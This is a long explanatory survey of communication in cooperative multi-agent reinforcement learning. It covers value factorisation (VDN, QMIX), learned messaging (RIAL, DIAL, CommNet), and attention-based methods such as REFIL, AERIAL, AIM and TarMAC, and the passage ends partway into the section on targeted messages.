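# Communication in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Targeted Messages, Incentive Messages and Trust Between Agents

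## What messages can do for a team that sees only part of its world

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the study of how several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is a program that controls one body or device, such as a unit in a strategy game, a car at a junction or a robot in a warehouse. At every step each agent picks an action, the surroundings change, and the team receives a single number that scores the overall result but not each agent's contribution. Over many repetitions the agents adjust their behaviour to increase the total of these scores.

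Most agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning see only part of their environment. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of test battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each unit sees nothing beyond a fixed radius, so it cannot distinguish a distant teammate from a dead one. A message could resolve this if the agents had a way to send one and had learned how to use it.

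However, a message affects its receiver only as much as the design allows. The strength of that effect may be set by the sender, the receiver, or a rule that neither can change.

### The standard model

Researchers usually describe the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states of the world, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and three functions that determine state transitions, rewards and observations. At each step, the world is in a state s that no agent sees. Each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and these simultaneous choices form the joint action **a**. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, **a**, s′), the team receives the reward R(s, **a**), and each agent receives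 a private observation oᵢ whose probability depends on the joint action and the new state. The process either ends after a fixed number of steps or continues with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ.

In a Dec-POMDP, a policy maps an agent's own history hᵢ, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far, to an action. It uses the history because a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with a memory. The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

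That search is very hard. Amato calculates that in a modest case, with four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and histories ten steps long, the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) presents a proof, dating from 2000, that the problem with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This means that the worst cases take time that grows doubly exponentially, and that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The problem is much easier for a single agent with a partial view (PSPACE), and easier still for one that sees everything (P). So the learning methods described below look for good policies without guaranteeing the best one.

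### Action values and the joint value

Many of these methods are based on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a score, called an action value and written Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), for each action it could take. For a single agent, the score estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes the action now and acts well afterwards. After every step, the learning rule moves the score a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted best score at the next step. The agent normally takes the action with the highest score, but in training it sometimes takes a random one to find out what happens.

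A team has the same kind of score for each combination of actions **a**, called the joint value, Q(**h**, **a**), where **h** is the histories of all the agents.

A team could be treated as one large agent that learns the joint value directly, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, also found that such a learner could settle on a policy in which one agent works and the other does nothing, which they call the lazy agent problem. Once the first agent has become useful, the second agent's exploration lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. Letting every agent learn alone from the shared reward avoids the huge table of joint actions, but then each agent receives rewards caused by teammates it cannot see, and its environment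 keeps changing because those teammates are also learning.

The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm may use every agent's history and often the true state of the world. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and any messages it receives. The remaining problem is to learn a joint value during training that splits cleanly into separate action values for the agents to use during execution.

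Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, split it in the simplest way:

Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The algorithm compares the sum of the agents' scores with the observed team reward plus the discounted best sum at the next step. It passes the error back through the addition to every agent's network, so no agent needs a reward of its own. Only the sum is a forecast of the team's reward, and an individual score doesn't predict anything by itself. But the sum is largest when each score is largest, so if every agent picks the action with its own highest score, the team has picked the joint action with the highest sum.

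QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, rests on the observation that addition is more than this argument needs. It is enough that the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Switching one agent in any joint action to its own highest-scored action raises that agent's value or leaves it the same. The other agents' values do not change, so the joint value cannot fall. After every agent has been switched in turn, each is taking its highest-scored action, and the joint value is at least as high as at the start. This holds for any starting joint action, so no other joint action has a higher value. Each agent can therefore choose alone, and training can find the best joint action with one small search per agent.

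In QMIX, a small neural network called the mixing network combines the agents' individual values into the joint value. Its weights cannot be negative, which enforces the condition. Other networks compute those weights from the true state of the world, so the same individual values can combine differently in different situations. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each agent keeps only its own values.

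Rashid and colleagues use a two-step game to show how QMIX's extra freedom helps. The first agent's opening move selects one of two pay-off tables. In the first table, the team gets 7 whatever it does. In the second, it gets 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if just one of them does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of separate values fits the second table. VDN estimates that table's top pay-off at about 6.5, so its team chooses the first table and gets 7. QMIX learns the correct value of 8, and its team gets that pay-off.

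QMIX also has two limits. First, if an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, no function of this kind fits exactly, although the agents may still choose well. The second limit concerns what the agents know, and a very small game can show it.

### A game with one missing bit

Two agents, A and B, each choose between a left and a right button. Either left or right is correct, with equal probability, and only A sees which. The team gets a reward of 1 if both agents press the correct button and 0 otherwise.

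Without messages, B's choice cannot depend on which button gives the reward. Whether B always presses left, always presses right or tosses a coin, it is correct half the time. The best expected reward is therefore 0.5, which the team reaches if A uses its information to press the rewarded button. If A can send B one error-free bit, 0 for left and 1 for right, B can press the matching button and the team earns 1 every time. If sending the bit reduces the reward by c in each round, the team nets 1 − c, so the bit is worth sending whenever c is below 0.5.

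A mixing function cannot replace that bit. When left is the correct button, the joint value is 1 for left-left and 0 for the other three combinations. A QMIX-style mixing function can represent this exactly by giving each agent's correct press a value of 1 and its wrong press a value of 0, then taking the smaller value. But B must then score left above right when left is correct, and right above left when right is correct. B's history is the same in both cases, so it has only one pair of scores, which cannot be correct in both. Rashid and colleagues note that, in general, an agent unable to tell two states apart may rank its actions wrongly in one of them, and the mixing network then cannot represent the true joint value. Better training does not help, because B lacks the information when it acts. Sunehag and colleagues had already named the two remedies, memory and a communication channel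 from a teammate. In the button game there is nothing to remember, so only the channel is left. With the bit, B's history differs between the two cases, so it can rank its actions differently in each.

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that A incurs the message penalty c in every round. If silence carries no penalty and B has learned to press left when it hears nothing, A needs to send a message only when right is the correct choice. The average penalty then drops to c/2, and the channel is worth having whenever c is below 1. However, if a message is lost, B will press left when it should press right.

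### Free, costly and absent messages

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extend the Dec-POMDP with a set of messages for each agent and a reward penalty for sending them. At each step, the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and then act. Messages arrive instantly and without error, and all agents know this. Communication is free if no message lowers the reward, and absent if there are no messages or the penalty is prohibitive. The general case makes no assumption about the penalty, so it includes messages that lower the reward.

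With free messages, they prove, a team can do no better than to have every agent report its true observation at every step. The proof is an argument by imitation. Take a team that uses some other scheme, in which agents keep quiet at times or even lie. A team that shares everything can always copy it, because each member knows what all the others observed, and can work out what they would have said under the other scheme and how it would have acted on hearing it. Full sharing therefore earns at least as much. In effect it turns the team into one agent with many eyes, and the difficulty of finding the best policies drops accordingly. Pynadath and Tambe map out where this happens, with the classes running from P, the easiest, through NP and PSPACE to NEXP:

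| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages in general, including costly ones | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even together, their observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, where the agents have nothing to tell each other. The button game belongs in the second row, since A's observation alone reveals the state. In the two middle rows, adding a penalty for messages makes the problem as hard in the worst case as it is without messages. The team then has to work out when a message is worth the penalty, which depends on what the other agents already know and what they would do with the information.

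Practical systems have used rules of thumb. In STEAM, an earlier teamwork system by Tambe, an agent announces that the team has reached its goal if τ · C_mt > C_c. Here τ is the probability that the team will lose coordination without the message, C_mt is the cost of losing coordination, and C_c is the cost of the message. With τ = 0.5 and C_mt = 1, the rule gives the same threshold as the button game. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends too many messages in a considerable range of settings. They also derived an exact test for a single decision to send, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

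Under the assumptions of their free-message theorem, a receiver has no reason to discount a message, since every report is true, arrives intact and serves a goal that all the agents share. Real teams rarely meet these conditions. Amato adds that sharing everything is usually intractable anyway, because there are too many combined observations to handle. Agents then have to select and compress what they send, and the weight given to each message starts to matter.

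### How agents began to learn their messages

For a long time, designers wrote the messages by hand. Robot footballers, for example, broadcast their position and their distance from the ball. A few early projects let agents learn what to say, but only on very small tasks. In one, by Kasai and colleagues in 2008, agents hunting prey learned a code through Q-learning with tables of scores. In 2016, two groups working at the same time applied deep neural networks to the problem, and most later methods derive from their three designs.

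Two of the designs come from *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016). The first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action. Each agent's network scores the possible messages just as it scores the possible moves, and the agent sends the message with the highest score. Communication is hard to start because a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already understands it. Otherwise, the sender learns to give the message a low score.

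The button game has this defect. As long as B ignores the bit, A earns 0.5 on average whichever bit it sends, so it has no reason to prefer one code over another. B has no reason to attend to a bit that does not yet mean anything. Foerster and colleagues analyse a similar game, in which the team's reward depends on a digit seen by the sender, a digit seen by the receiver and the receiver's action. Until a code exists, every message has an average reward of zero, and the sender's learning signal is also zero.

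Their second design, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), relies on centralised training. During training, the sender's network passes its message to the receiver's network as a real number, so the two form one network. When the receiver's estimate of an action's value is wrong, the correction (the gradient) passes back through the channel and gives the direction in which the sender's message should change. In the same small game, this signal does not cancel out. Foerster and colleagues add noise to the channel, which pushes the messages towards two separate values, and after training they round each message to a single bit.

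In one experiment, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after four one-bit messages in each direction. DIAL found a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. The gap was smaller in a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. With three prisoners, both methods found the optimal strategy, and DIAL found it faster when all agents shared one network. With four prisoners, RIAL agents that each trained their own network did no better than agents that could not communicate.

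Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, took a different route with CommNet. Here a message is the sender's hidden state, the list of numbers by which its network summarises what it has seen. Each agent receives the plain average of the others' hidden states, combines it with its own, and may repeat the exchange before it acts:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ hₖ, summed over all agents k other than j

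where J is the number of agents. Gradients pass through an average without trouble, and the formula works for a team of any size.

CommNet was first tested on a game in which five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, must each pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity. Agents without messages covered 59% of the levers. CommNet covered 94% when it learned from reward alone, and 99% when it was trained on the correct answers. The 59% baseline is weak, since five agents pulling levers at random would cover about 67%, but most of the gain remains when CommNet is compared with random play instead. In a simulated road junction where cars saw only the cells next to them, messages cut the share of runs with a collision from 20.6% to 2.2% for the simplest network, and from 9.4% to 1.6% for one with a memory. Messages helped more when the cars could see less. On a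 harder road layout, the collision rate fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%, and results varied by about six points between training runs, so that difference may be due to chance.

The three designs differ in how much control the sender and receiver have over a message's effect. In RIAL and DIAL, the message is an input to the receiver's network, so its effect depends on what the receiver has learned. DIAL also uses the receiver's errors to shape what the sender communicates. CommNet averages teammates' messages with equal weight, regardless of their relevance. A sender can still reduce its influence by sending numbers close to zero, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many messages at the junction were of this kind. The receiver can scale the whole average up or down, but it cannot single out one sender. This hardly matters with one or two teammates, and *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement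 Learning with Communication* (2022) points out that the early tests of all three methods involved few agents. In a large team, averaging an urgent message with dozens of unimportant ones can obscure it.

### The choices a builder faces

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) divides learned communication into four problems: producing the content of a message, choosing when and with whom to communicate, combining the messages received, and using the result. Before tackling these, a designer has to decide how each agent represents what it sees, because an agent cannot report information that its network has not extracted. The designer then has to choose whom each agent addresses. Broadcasting to everyone is simple, but the traffic grows quickly with the size of the team.

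Designs also differ in how a message affects its receiver. All three 2016 designs use informative messages, which describe something and leave the receiver's network to draw the conclusion. A later family uses incentive messages, which are numbers that the sender adds directly to the receiver's action values. These shift much of the control to the sender. The receiver must also decide how much to trust a message. In the button game, B should trust A completely because the bit is never wrong. If the bit were wrong half the time, B would do just as well ignoring it.

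Finally, the builder needs to test the messages with a comparison that isolates their effect, because a team that scores well with messages may do so because of a larger network or better training. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, argue that papers tend to present complete algorithms, which makes it hard to see which part of the system a contribution changes. They propose treating communication, training mode and evaluation as separate, exchangeable modules. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 29 publications and found no method that is best for every problem, which is a good reason to make these choices one at a time.

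## Representing what an agent sees: attention over entities

Most neural networks take a fixed number of inputs, but a unit on a battlefield may see two other units at one moment and nine at the next. The designer therefore has to fit a changing number of objects into a fixed-size input. Researchers call these objects entities, and they include teammates, opponents, items and obstacles.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) of Rashid and colleagues, each observation is a list of numbers with a segment for every teammate and every enemy, and the environment fills the segment of an unseen unit with zeros. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the length of this list depends on the number of units in the battle. The set of actions also depends on the number of enemies, because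 each enemy has its own attack action. A network built for five units against six cannot accept the input from a battle of eight against nine.

A designer can instead reserve enough segments for the largest possible battle and fill the spare ones with a constant such as zero. The network then runs at every team size, but it has to learn when a zero marks an empty segment and when it is a real measurement. Each segment also has its own weights, so what the network learns about an enemy listed second does not carry over when the same enemy is listed fifth.

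De Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, measured the effect of such padding. They trained teams of one to eight simulated drones to collect data from up to 36 ground sensors, once with padded lists and once with an attention-based network. On this task, padding mostly slowed learning. The attention network reached a sustained success rate of 90% after 5.3 million training steps and the padded one after 9.8 million, but by the end of training, at 25 million steps, both succeeded almost every time. The attention network finished its missions 7.2 seconds sooner on average, although its success rate with a single drone was 6.5 percentage points lower. Each figure comes from one training run, so a repeat could change the gaps.

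Another option is to summarise the team with statistics. *PLATO* (2026), a method for teams whose members and tasks change, takes the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature across the agents present. The summary has the same length for any team, and the order of the agents does not affect it. But it treats every agent alike and does not record which features belong to the same agent, so a low minimum health and a low minimum distance could come from one agent or two. Attention also produces a fixed-length summary that does not depend on order, but it adds a learned weight for each entity.

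### How attention works

The network starts with a list of features xₑ for each entity e, such as its position, health and type. Three learned matrices turn these features into shorter lists:

- The query, q = W^Q xₐ, comes from the features of the observing agent a and represents the kind of information that is useful to it.
- The key, kₑ = W^K xₑ, represents the kind of information that entity e has to offer.
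- The value, vₑ = W^V xₑ, is the information that entity e contributes to the result.

(This "value" is just a list of numbers and has nothing to do with action values.) The network multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high score when the two match. It divides the score by the square root of their length d, so that longer lists do not produce larger scores for that reason alone:

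scoreₑ = (q · kₑ) / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

wₑ = exp(scoreₑ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ wₑ vₑ. It has the same length whether the agent sees two entities or twenty.

Suppose an agent sees three entities with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are the single numbers 3, 6 and 9, the output is about 4.3.

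If the third entity moves behind a wall, an observability mask replaces its score with minus infinity. The mask is a table of ones and zeros that records which agent can see which entity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the other two exponentials add up to 10.11, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0, and the output falls to about 3.8. The first entity still has about 2.7 times the weight of the second, because the third entity's weight of 0.09 is split between them in proportion to their previous weights.

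In the first calculation, the third entity had a score of 0 and still received 9% of the weight. Filling a hidden entity's features with zeros can therefore leave it with some of the attention, while a mask removes it completely.

Networks usually run several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own three matrices, and join the outputs. One head might give most weight to nearby enemies and another to wounded teammates, although nothing forces the heads to specialise like this. The size of the matrices does not depend on the number of entities, so the same trained network can process a larger or smaller battle.

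The observing agent's network computes the query, the keys and the values, so an enemy or a teammate affects the weight it receives only through its visible features. The same calculation can combine incoming messages. In that case, the sender may supply the key and so influence the weight its message receives (see "Choosing when to send and to whom").

Because the weights always add up to 1, they rank entities against each other without measuring how useful any of them is. An agent that sees only an irrelevant object still gives it a weight of 1. In practice, an agent can usually observe itself too, so it can give itself some of the weight.

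### REFIL: learning to ignore irrelevant entities

An agent that has fought in teams of three should be able to use that experience in a team of eight. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a football attacker who has broken through the defence and has only the goalkeeper to beat, whether the match is five-a-side or eleven-a-side. If the attacker's value estimate depends on the players left behind, the two situations look different and the attacker has to learn each one separately.

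REFIL (randomised entity-wise factorisation for imagined learning) builds on a version of QMIX, the value-mixing method described earlier, that replaces the fixed-length inputs with attention. Each agent's network applies one attention layer with an observability mask, then a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step, and outputs the agent's action values. The networks that generate the mixing weights also use attention, so they can handle any number of agents. These networks need no mask because they run only in training, when the full state is available.

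The agent's network can have only one attention layer, because a second could pass information between agents in a system that is supposed to have no messages. Suppose agent A sees B, and B sees C, but A cannot see C. After one layer, B's row in the calculation contains information about C. A second layer would let A read that row and so learn about C, which would amount to a message from B to A.

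REFIL adds a second training task to this network. For each episode the algorithm draws a number p between 0 and 1, then places each entity in the first group with probability p and otherwise in the second. The groups stay the same for the whole episode. The algorithm then runs each agent's network two extra times, once with only the visible entities in the agent's own group and once with only the visible entities in the other group. A team of eight agents thus produces sixteen values. A mixing network combines them into an auxiliary estimate of the joint value, and training pushes this estimate towards the same target as the ordinary one. The total error is

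L = (1 − λ) · L_Q + λ · L_aux

where L_Q is the usual QMIX error, L_aux is the error of the auxiliary estimate, and λ is 0.5 in the main experiments.

If an agent's random group contains every entity that matters, the value from that group is already accurate, and the mixing network can rely on it. The agent has then practised the situation without the irrelevant entities, as it would in a smaller battle. After training, the agent no longer uses the random groups and acts on everything it can see.

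Iqbal and colleagues used a small game to test whether the random choice of groups matters. Eight agents, split into two teams, stand in a ring of six cells. At each step, an agent can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay. All agents share a reward of 2.5 whenever one team has gathered in a single cell, a penalty of 2.5 if that team breaks up again, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. An agent can play perfectly while ignoring the other team, so the designers know which entities are irrelevant in this game.

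Splitting the entities by their true teams did not significantly improve on attention-based QMIX. Over 12 runs, random splits did better, and random splits drawn only from within the true teams did best. One explanation is that random splits sometimes isolate a pair of agents in neighbouring cells. That situation recurs under every team assignment, so what the network learns from it applies widely.

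For the main test Iqbal and colleagues changed SMAC so that the number and type of units varied between episodes. Each side had the same units, in one of three families of battle:

- three to eight Zealots and Stalkers, which are melee and ranged fighters
- three to six Zealots and Stalkers with up to two Colossi, which are large walking machines
- three to six Marines and Marauders with up to two medical units.

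Each method trained for 10 million steps, with six runs per setting. REFIL had the highest win rate in all three families. Replacing attention with a plain average of the entities gave poor results, and taking the maximum was slightly worse. The averaging network had a similar number of parameters to the attention network, so the learned weights improved performance.

Whether the random groups help depends on how the agents' values are combined and on the weight λ. A network that adds up the agents' values, as VDN does, instead of mixing them did much worse with the random groups than without them. The reliability of an estimate from half the entities depends on what the other half is doing, and a plain sum cannot adjust for that. On the Zealot and Stalker battles, a moderate λ gave the best results, but with λ = 1 the agents learned nothing significant, probably because they never practised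 with the full view that they have to act on.

REFIL took about 24 hours to train on StarCraft, compared with 16 hours for attention-based QMIX. The comparison measures training in game steps, so it does not account for REFIL's extra computation. On standard SMAC, where team sizes are fixed, a version of REFIL without attention improved on QMIX in two of three battles.

### Team sizes that the agents have not met

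The REFIL experiments mixed team sizes during training. A harder test is to train on some sizes and test on others. Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) did this in *STAIRS-Former* with agents that learned from recorded battles. In one set, the recordings covered three Marines against three, five against six and nine against ten, and the tests included nine other match-ups, up to thirteen against fifteen.

HiSSD, the best earlier method for this setting, uses a single attention layer. Its attention weights were nearly uniform across entities, both at the team sizes it had trained on and at new ones. The network could weight some entities more than others, but it was close to taking a plain average.

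STAIRS-Former changes three things. It stacks several attention layers, which doesn't leak unobserved information here because each layer uses only the agent's own observations. It keeps two memories, one updated at every step and one at longer intervals. During training, it also hides entities at random, a simpler method similar to REFIL's random groups.

Averaged over three sets of battles and four qualities of recording, STAIRS-Former won 77.9% of battles at familiar sizes and 64.0% at new ones, compared with 64.8% and 54.7% for HiSSD. But HiSSD was slightly ahead with expert recordings of the harder Marine battles, and neither method won more than 9% of battles with thirteen Marines against fifteen.

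At the new sizes, the win rate fell from 64.0% to 61.8% without the random hiding, to 60.6% without the memory design, and to 60.2% without the deeper attention. Removing all three lowered it to 53.2%, close to HiSSD's. No single part, including attention, accounts for most of the gain.

Jeon and colleagues also tracked the attention weights during one battle between two teams of three Marines. The agents first gave most weight to themselves, shifted it to the enemies on contact, and later gave some to a weakened teammate. This pattern fits a sensible tactic, but one battle is not enough to show that the weights caused the agents to use it.

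### Attention in training and attention in execution

Systems that use the same attention formula can place very different demands on agents after training. Many designs use attention only in a critic, a network that estimates how good the team's actions are and guides the training of the actor, a separate network that chooses those actions. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is an early example, in which attention selects the information relevant to the critic's estimate. In *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG* (2018), the critic receives the observations and actions of all agents, while each actor receives only its own observation. The critic is not needed after training, so the deployed agents do not use attention over their teammates or exchange any information.

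*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) puts attention in the actor as well, so that agents can use their teammates' internal representations when they choose an action. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar design, in which one transformer, a network built from attention layers, processes the whole team's observations. Each agent has its own action probabilities, but they can depend on what every other agent observes. Such a team needs a central computer or a communication link while it acts, even if the shared information is not described as messages.

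This requirement is easy to overlook in the drone system of de Souza Lamenza and colleagues. Each drone's actor uses attention over the positions of nearby drones and uncollected sensors. The simulation assumes that the drones share their positions and the status of the sensors over a reliable link, so the actor is already attending to the content of messages, even though the entities look like things the drone can see.

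### AERIAL: attention over memories

Attention used only in training can still change how agents behave, because it changes what they learn from. Many methods give the critic or mixing network the true state of the world, on the assumption that more accurate information improves training. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) found in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a centralised critic does not always help and that values based on the true state can do harm.

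*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) explains the harm with a standard puzzle called Dec-Tiger. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Each agent can either listen, which loses the team 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time, or open a door. If both agents open the safe door, the team gains 20 points. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100.

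Suppose the tiger is on the right, and after listening once, one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. The two reports cancel out, so each side is equally likely. If both agents now open the same door, the expected reward is

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−50) = −15

Listening again reduces the team's reward by only 2, so it is the better choice when one step remains. But a value function that receives the true state assigns a value of 20 to opening the left door, since the tiger is on the right. Agents trained with this function learn to open a door as if they had access to the tiger's location, which is available only to the training algorithm.

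AERIAL, the method of Phan and colleagues, gives the mixing network the agents' combined memories instead of the true state. Each agent has a recurrent network whose memory summarises what that agent has observed and done, and an attention layer with four heads combines these memories during training. The joint value therefore depends on the information the agents have when they act. After training, each agent acts only on its own memory.

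The network uses attention to learn how the agents' memories are related. In the tiger puzzle, each agent hears "left" half the time overall. If the reports were independent, the first agent would hear "left" and the second "right" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But both agents are listening to the same tiger, so the true probability is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13.

In a four-step version of the puzzle, the best possible average return is 4.8. Over 50 runs, the methods that used the true state averaged about −15, because both agents opened the same door without listening first. Using the memories without attention gave about −8, the return from listening four times and never opening a door. AERIAL averaged about 0, the best of the group but still well below the optimum.

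On standard SMAC, where observations contain no random errors, AERIAL had much less to correct. The table shows its win rates beside those of QMIX and MAPPO, a widely used actor-critic method:

| Battle | AERIAL | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 95% | 95% | 69% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 97% | 90% | 77% |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 52% | 59% | 90% |
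| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 96% | 81% | 74% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 77% | 67% | 61% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 18% | 2% | 21% |

Phan and colleagues regard most SMAC battles as solved, so they do not claim a significant advantage from these results. They built a harder version called MessySMAC, which flips the sign of an observation's measurements with 15% probability and starts each battle after ten random moves. AERIAL did best in all six of these battles, over 20 runs each. The version without attention came second in five of them, so both the memories and the attention contributed. A version that received the agents' complete raw histories and the true state did worst in all six, which suggests giving the mixing network more information is not enough.

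Every method won fewer battles as the error rate rose, although AERIAL kept its lead. Better training can teach an agent to be careful with unreliable observations, but it cannot give the agent the correct ones.

### What attention cannot recover

In the button game from the previous section, agent B sees the same thing whichever button is correct, so the attention weights and output are the same too. Attention can rank the things an agent sees, but the agent needs memory, inference or a message to learn about anything hidden.

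Memory helps when the agent saw the missing fact earlier, as with an enemy that has just stepped out of view. REFIL and AERIAL both include a recurrent memory for this reason, but common benchmarks may hardly test whether agents can use memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Abel and Storkey, 2026) found that agents that react only to the current observation did as well as agents with memory in more than half of the scenarios. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that on several modern benchmarks, either policies without memory match or beat policies with it, or the learned policies hardly depend on observations or history. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a method can handle hidden information.

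### AIM: inferring what a teammate sees

Besides remembering what it has seen, an agent can use its observations of teammates to estimate what they know and what they will do. *Think How Your Teammates Think* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes AIM, a method in which agents make these estimates instead of communicating. Each agent builds three descriptions of every teammate from its own observations.

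The agent first reconstructs the teammate's view. It recalculates the position of everything on its map relative to the teammate and keeps only the part that both can see. A recurrent network turns a sequence of these views into a history.

Next, it estimates the teammate's belief, a list of numbers meant to capture the reasons behind the teammate's decisions. Training pushes this list to carry information about the teammate's actions, an idea inspired by MAIC's teammate model, and to change little between steps. The belief estimate starts from the agent's own history, not the reconstructed view.

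Finally, the agent combines the history and the belief to predict the teammate's action. During training, the algorithm compares the prediction with the real action and uses the error to improve all earlier steps. After training, none of these steps requires a message.

Some of these descriptions will be wrong, so AIM filters them. A small network scores how accurate each reconstructed view is likely to be, and the agent keeps the k teammates with the highest scores. Training pushes any two agents to give each other similar scores, and each agent to score its own view highest. Neither target compares a reconstruction with what the teammate saw. Wu and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to give similar inputs similar scores, so a high score is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

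Attention then combines the estimated beliefs of the remaining teammates. The query comes from the agent's own history, the keys from the reconstructed histories and the values from the estimated beliefs. The agent computes its action values from the weighted sum and its own history. Because there is no sender, the acting agent alone decides how much weight to give each teammate's estimated belief.

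Wu and colleagues tested AIM on SMAC, SMACv2 (a successor with random starting positions and unit types), simple pursuit and deception games, and simulated football, with five runs per setting. Their baselines included MAIC and T2MAC, two methods that do send messages. AIM beat both in three of the hardest SMAC battles, and on SMACv2 it matched or beat them.

They also checked whose perspective works best for the belief. The table compares QMIX, a version of AIM that estimates the belief from the reconstructed view of the teammate, and the full method, which uses the agent's own history:

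| Battle | QMIX | Belief from the teammate's view | Belief from the agent's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines against 9 | 87.2% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 0% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0% | 53.6% | 67.6% |

The reconstructed view leaves out whatever the teammate sees beyond the overlap, and its errors carry over into the belief. Removing the belief, the action prediction or the filters also lowered performance. Win rates rose with k, the number of teammates kept, up to a point and then fell, as extra descriptions added more noise than information. AIM uses the same k throughout, and Wu and colleagues leave a flexible k to future work.

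These results do not show that agents can do without messages. Wu and colleagues suggest that communication adds little when agents are close together, because their views overlap. Abel and Storkey's findings support the same caution, since messages can contribute little on a benchmark that rarely requires hidden information. The comparison also covers only two communication methods, and either may have used its channel badly.

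AIM only helps when a teammate's hidden knowledge affects something the agent can observe. If A pressed its button first and B could watch, B could work out the correct side from A's choice and would not need a message. But in the button game both agents press at the same time, so B has nothing to infer from and would still be right only half the time with AIM.

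## Choosing when to send and to whom

If twenty agents each send a message to every teammate, the team transmits 20 × 19 = 380 messages per step. Many of these will be useless to the agent that receives them. A designer can limit the effect of irrelevant messages on the receiver by giving them less weight, but saving bandwidth requires preventing agents from sending them.

Maisonhaute and colleagues define targeted communication as a design in which agents can choose whom to communicate with. The sender or the receiver may make this choice, or a fixed rule may determine it, and each arrangement needs its own way of learning which messages are useful.

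### TarMAC: matching messages to receivers

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, applied the attention calculation from the previous section to incoming messages. Each agent i broadcasts a message with two parts, a signature kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The signature can describe the kind of agent that the message is meant for, and the value is the content. Each receiver j computes a query qⱼ from its own memory. The match between query and signature sets the attention weight αⱼᵢ, and the receiver's network gets the weighted sum cⱼ as an extra input at the next step:

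αⱼᵢ = softmax(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d), taken over all messages i

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

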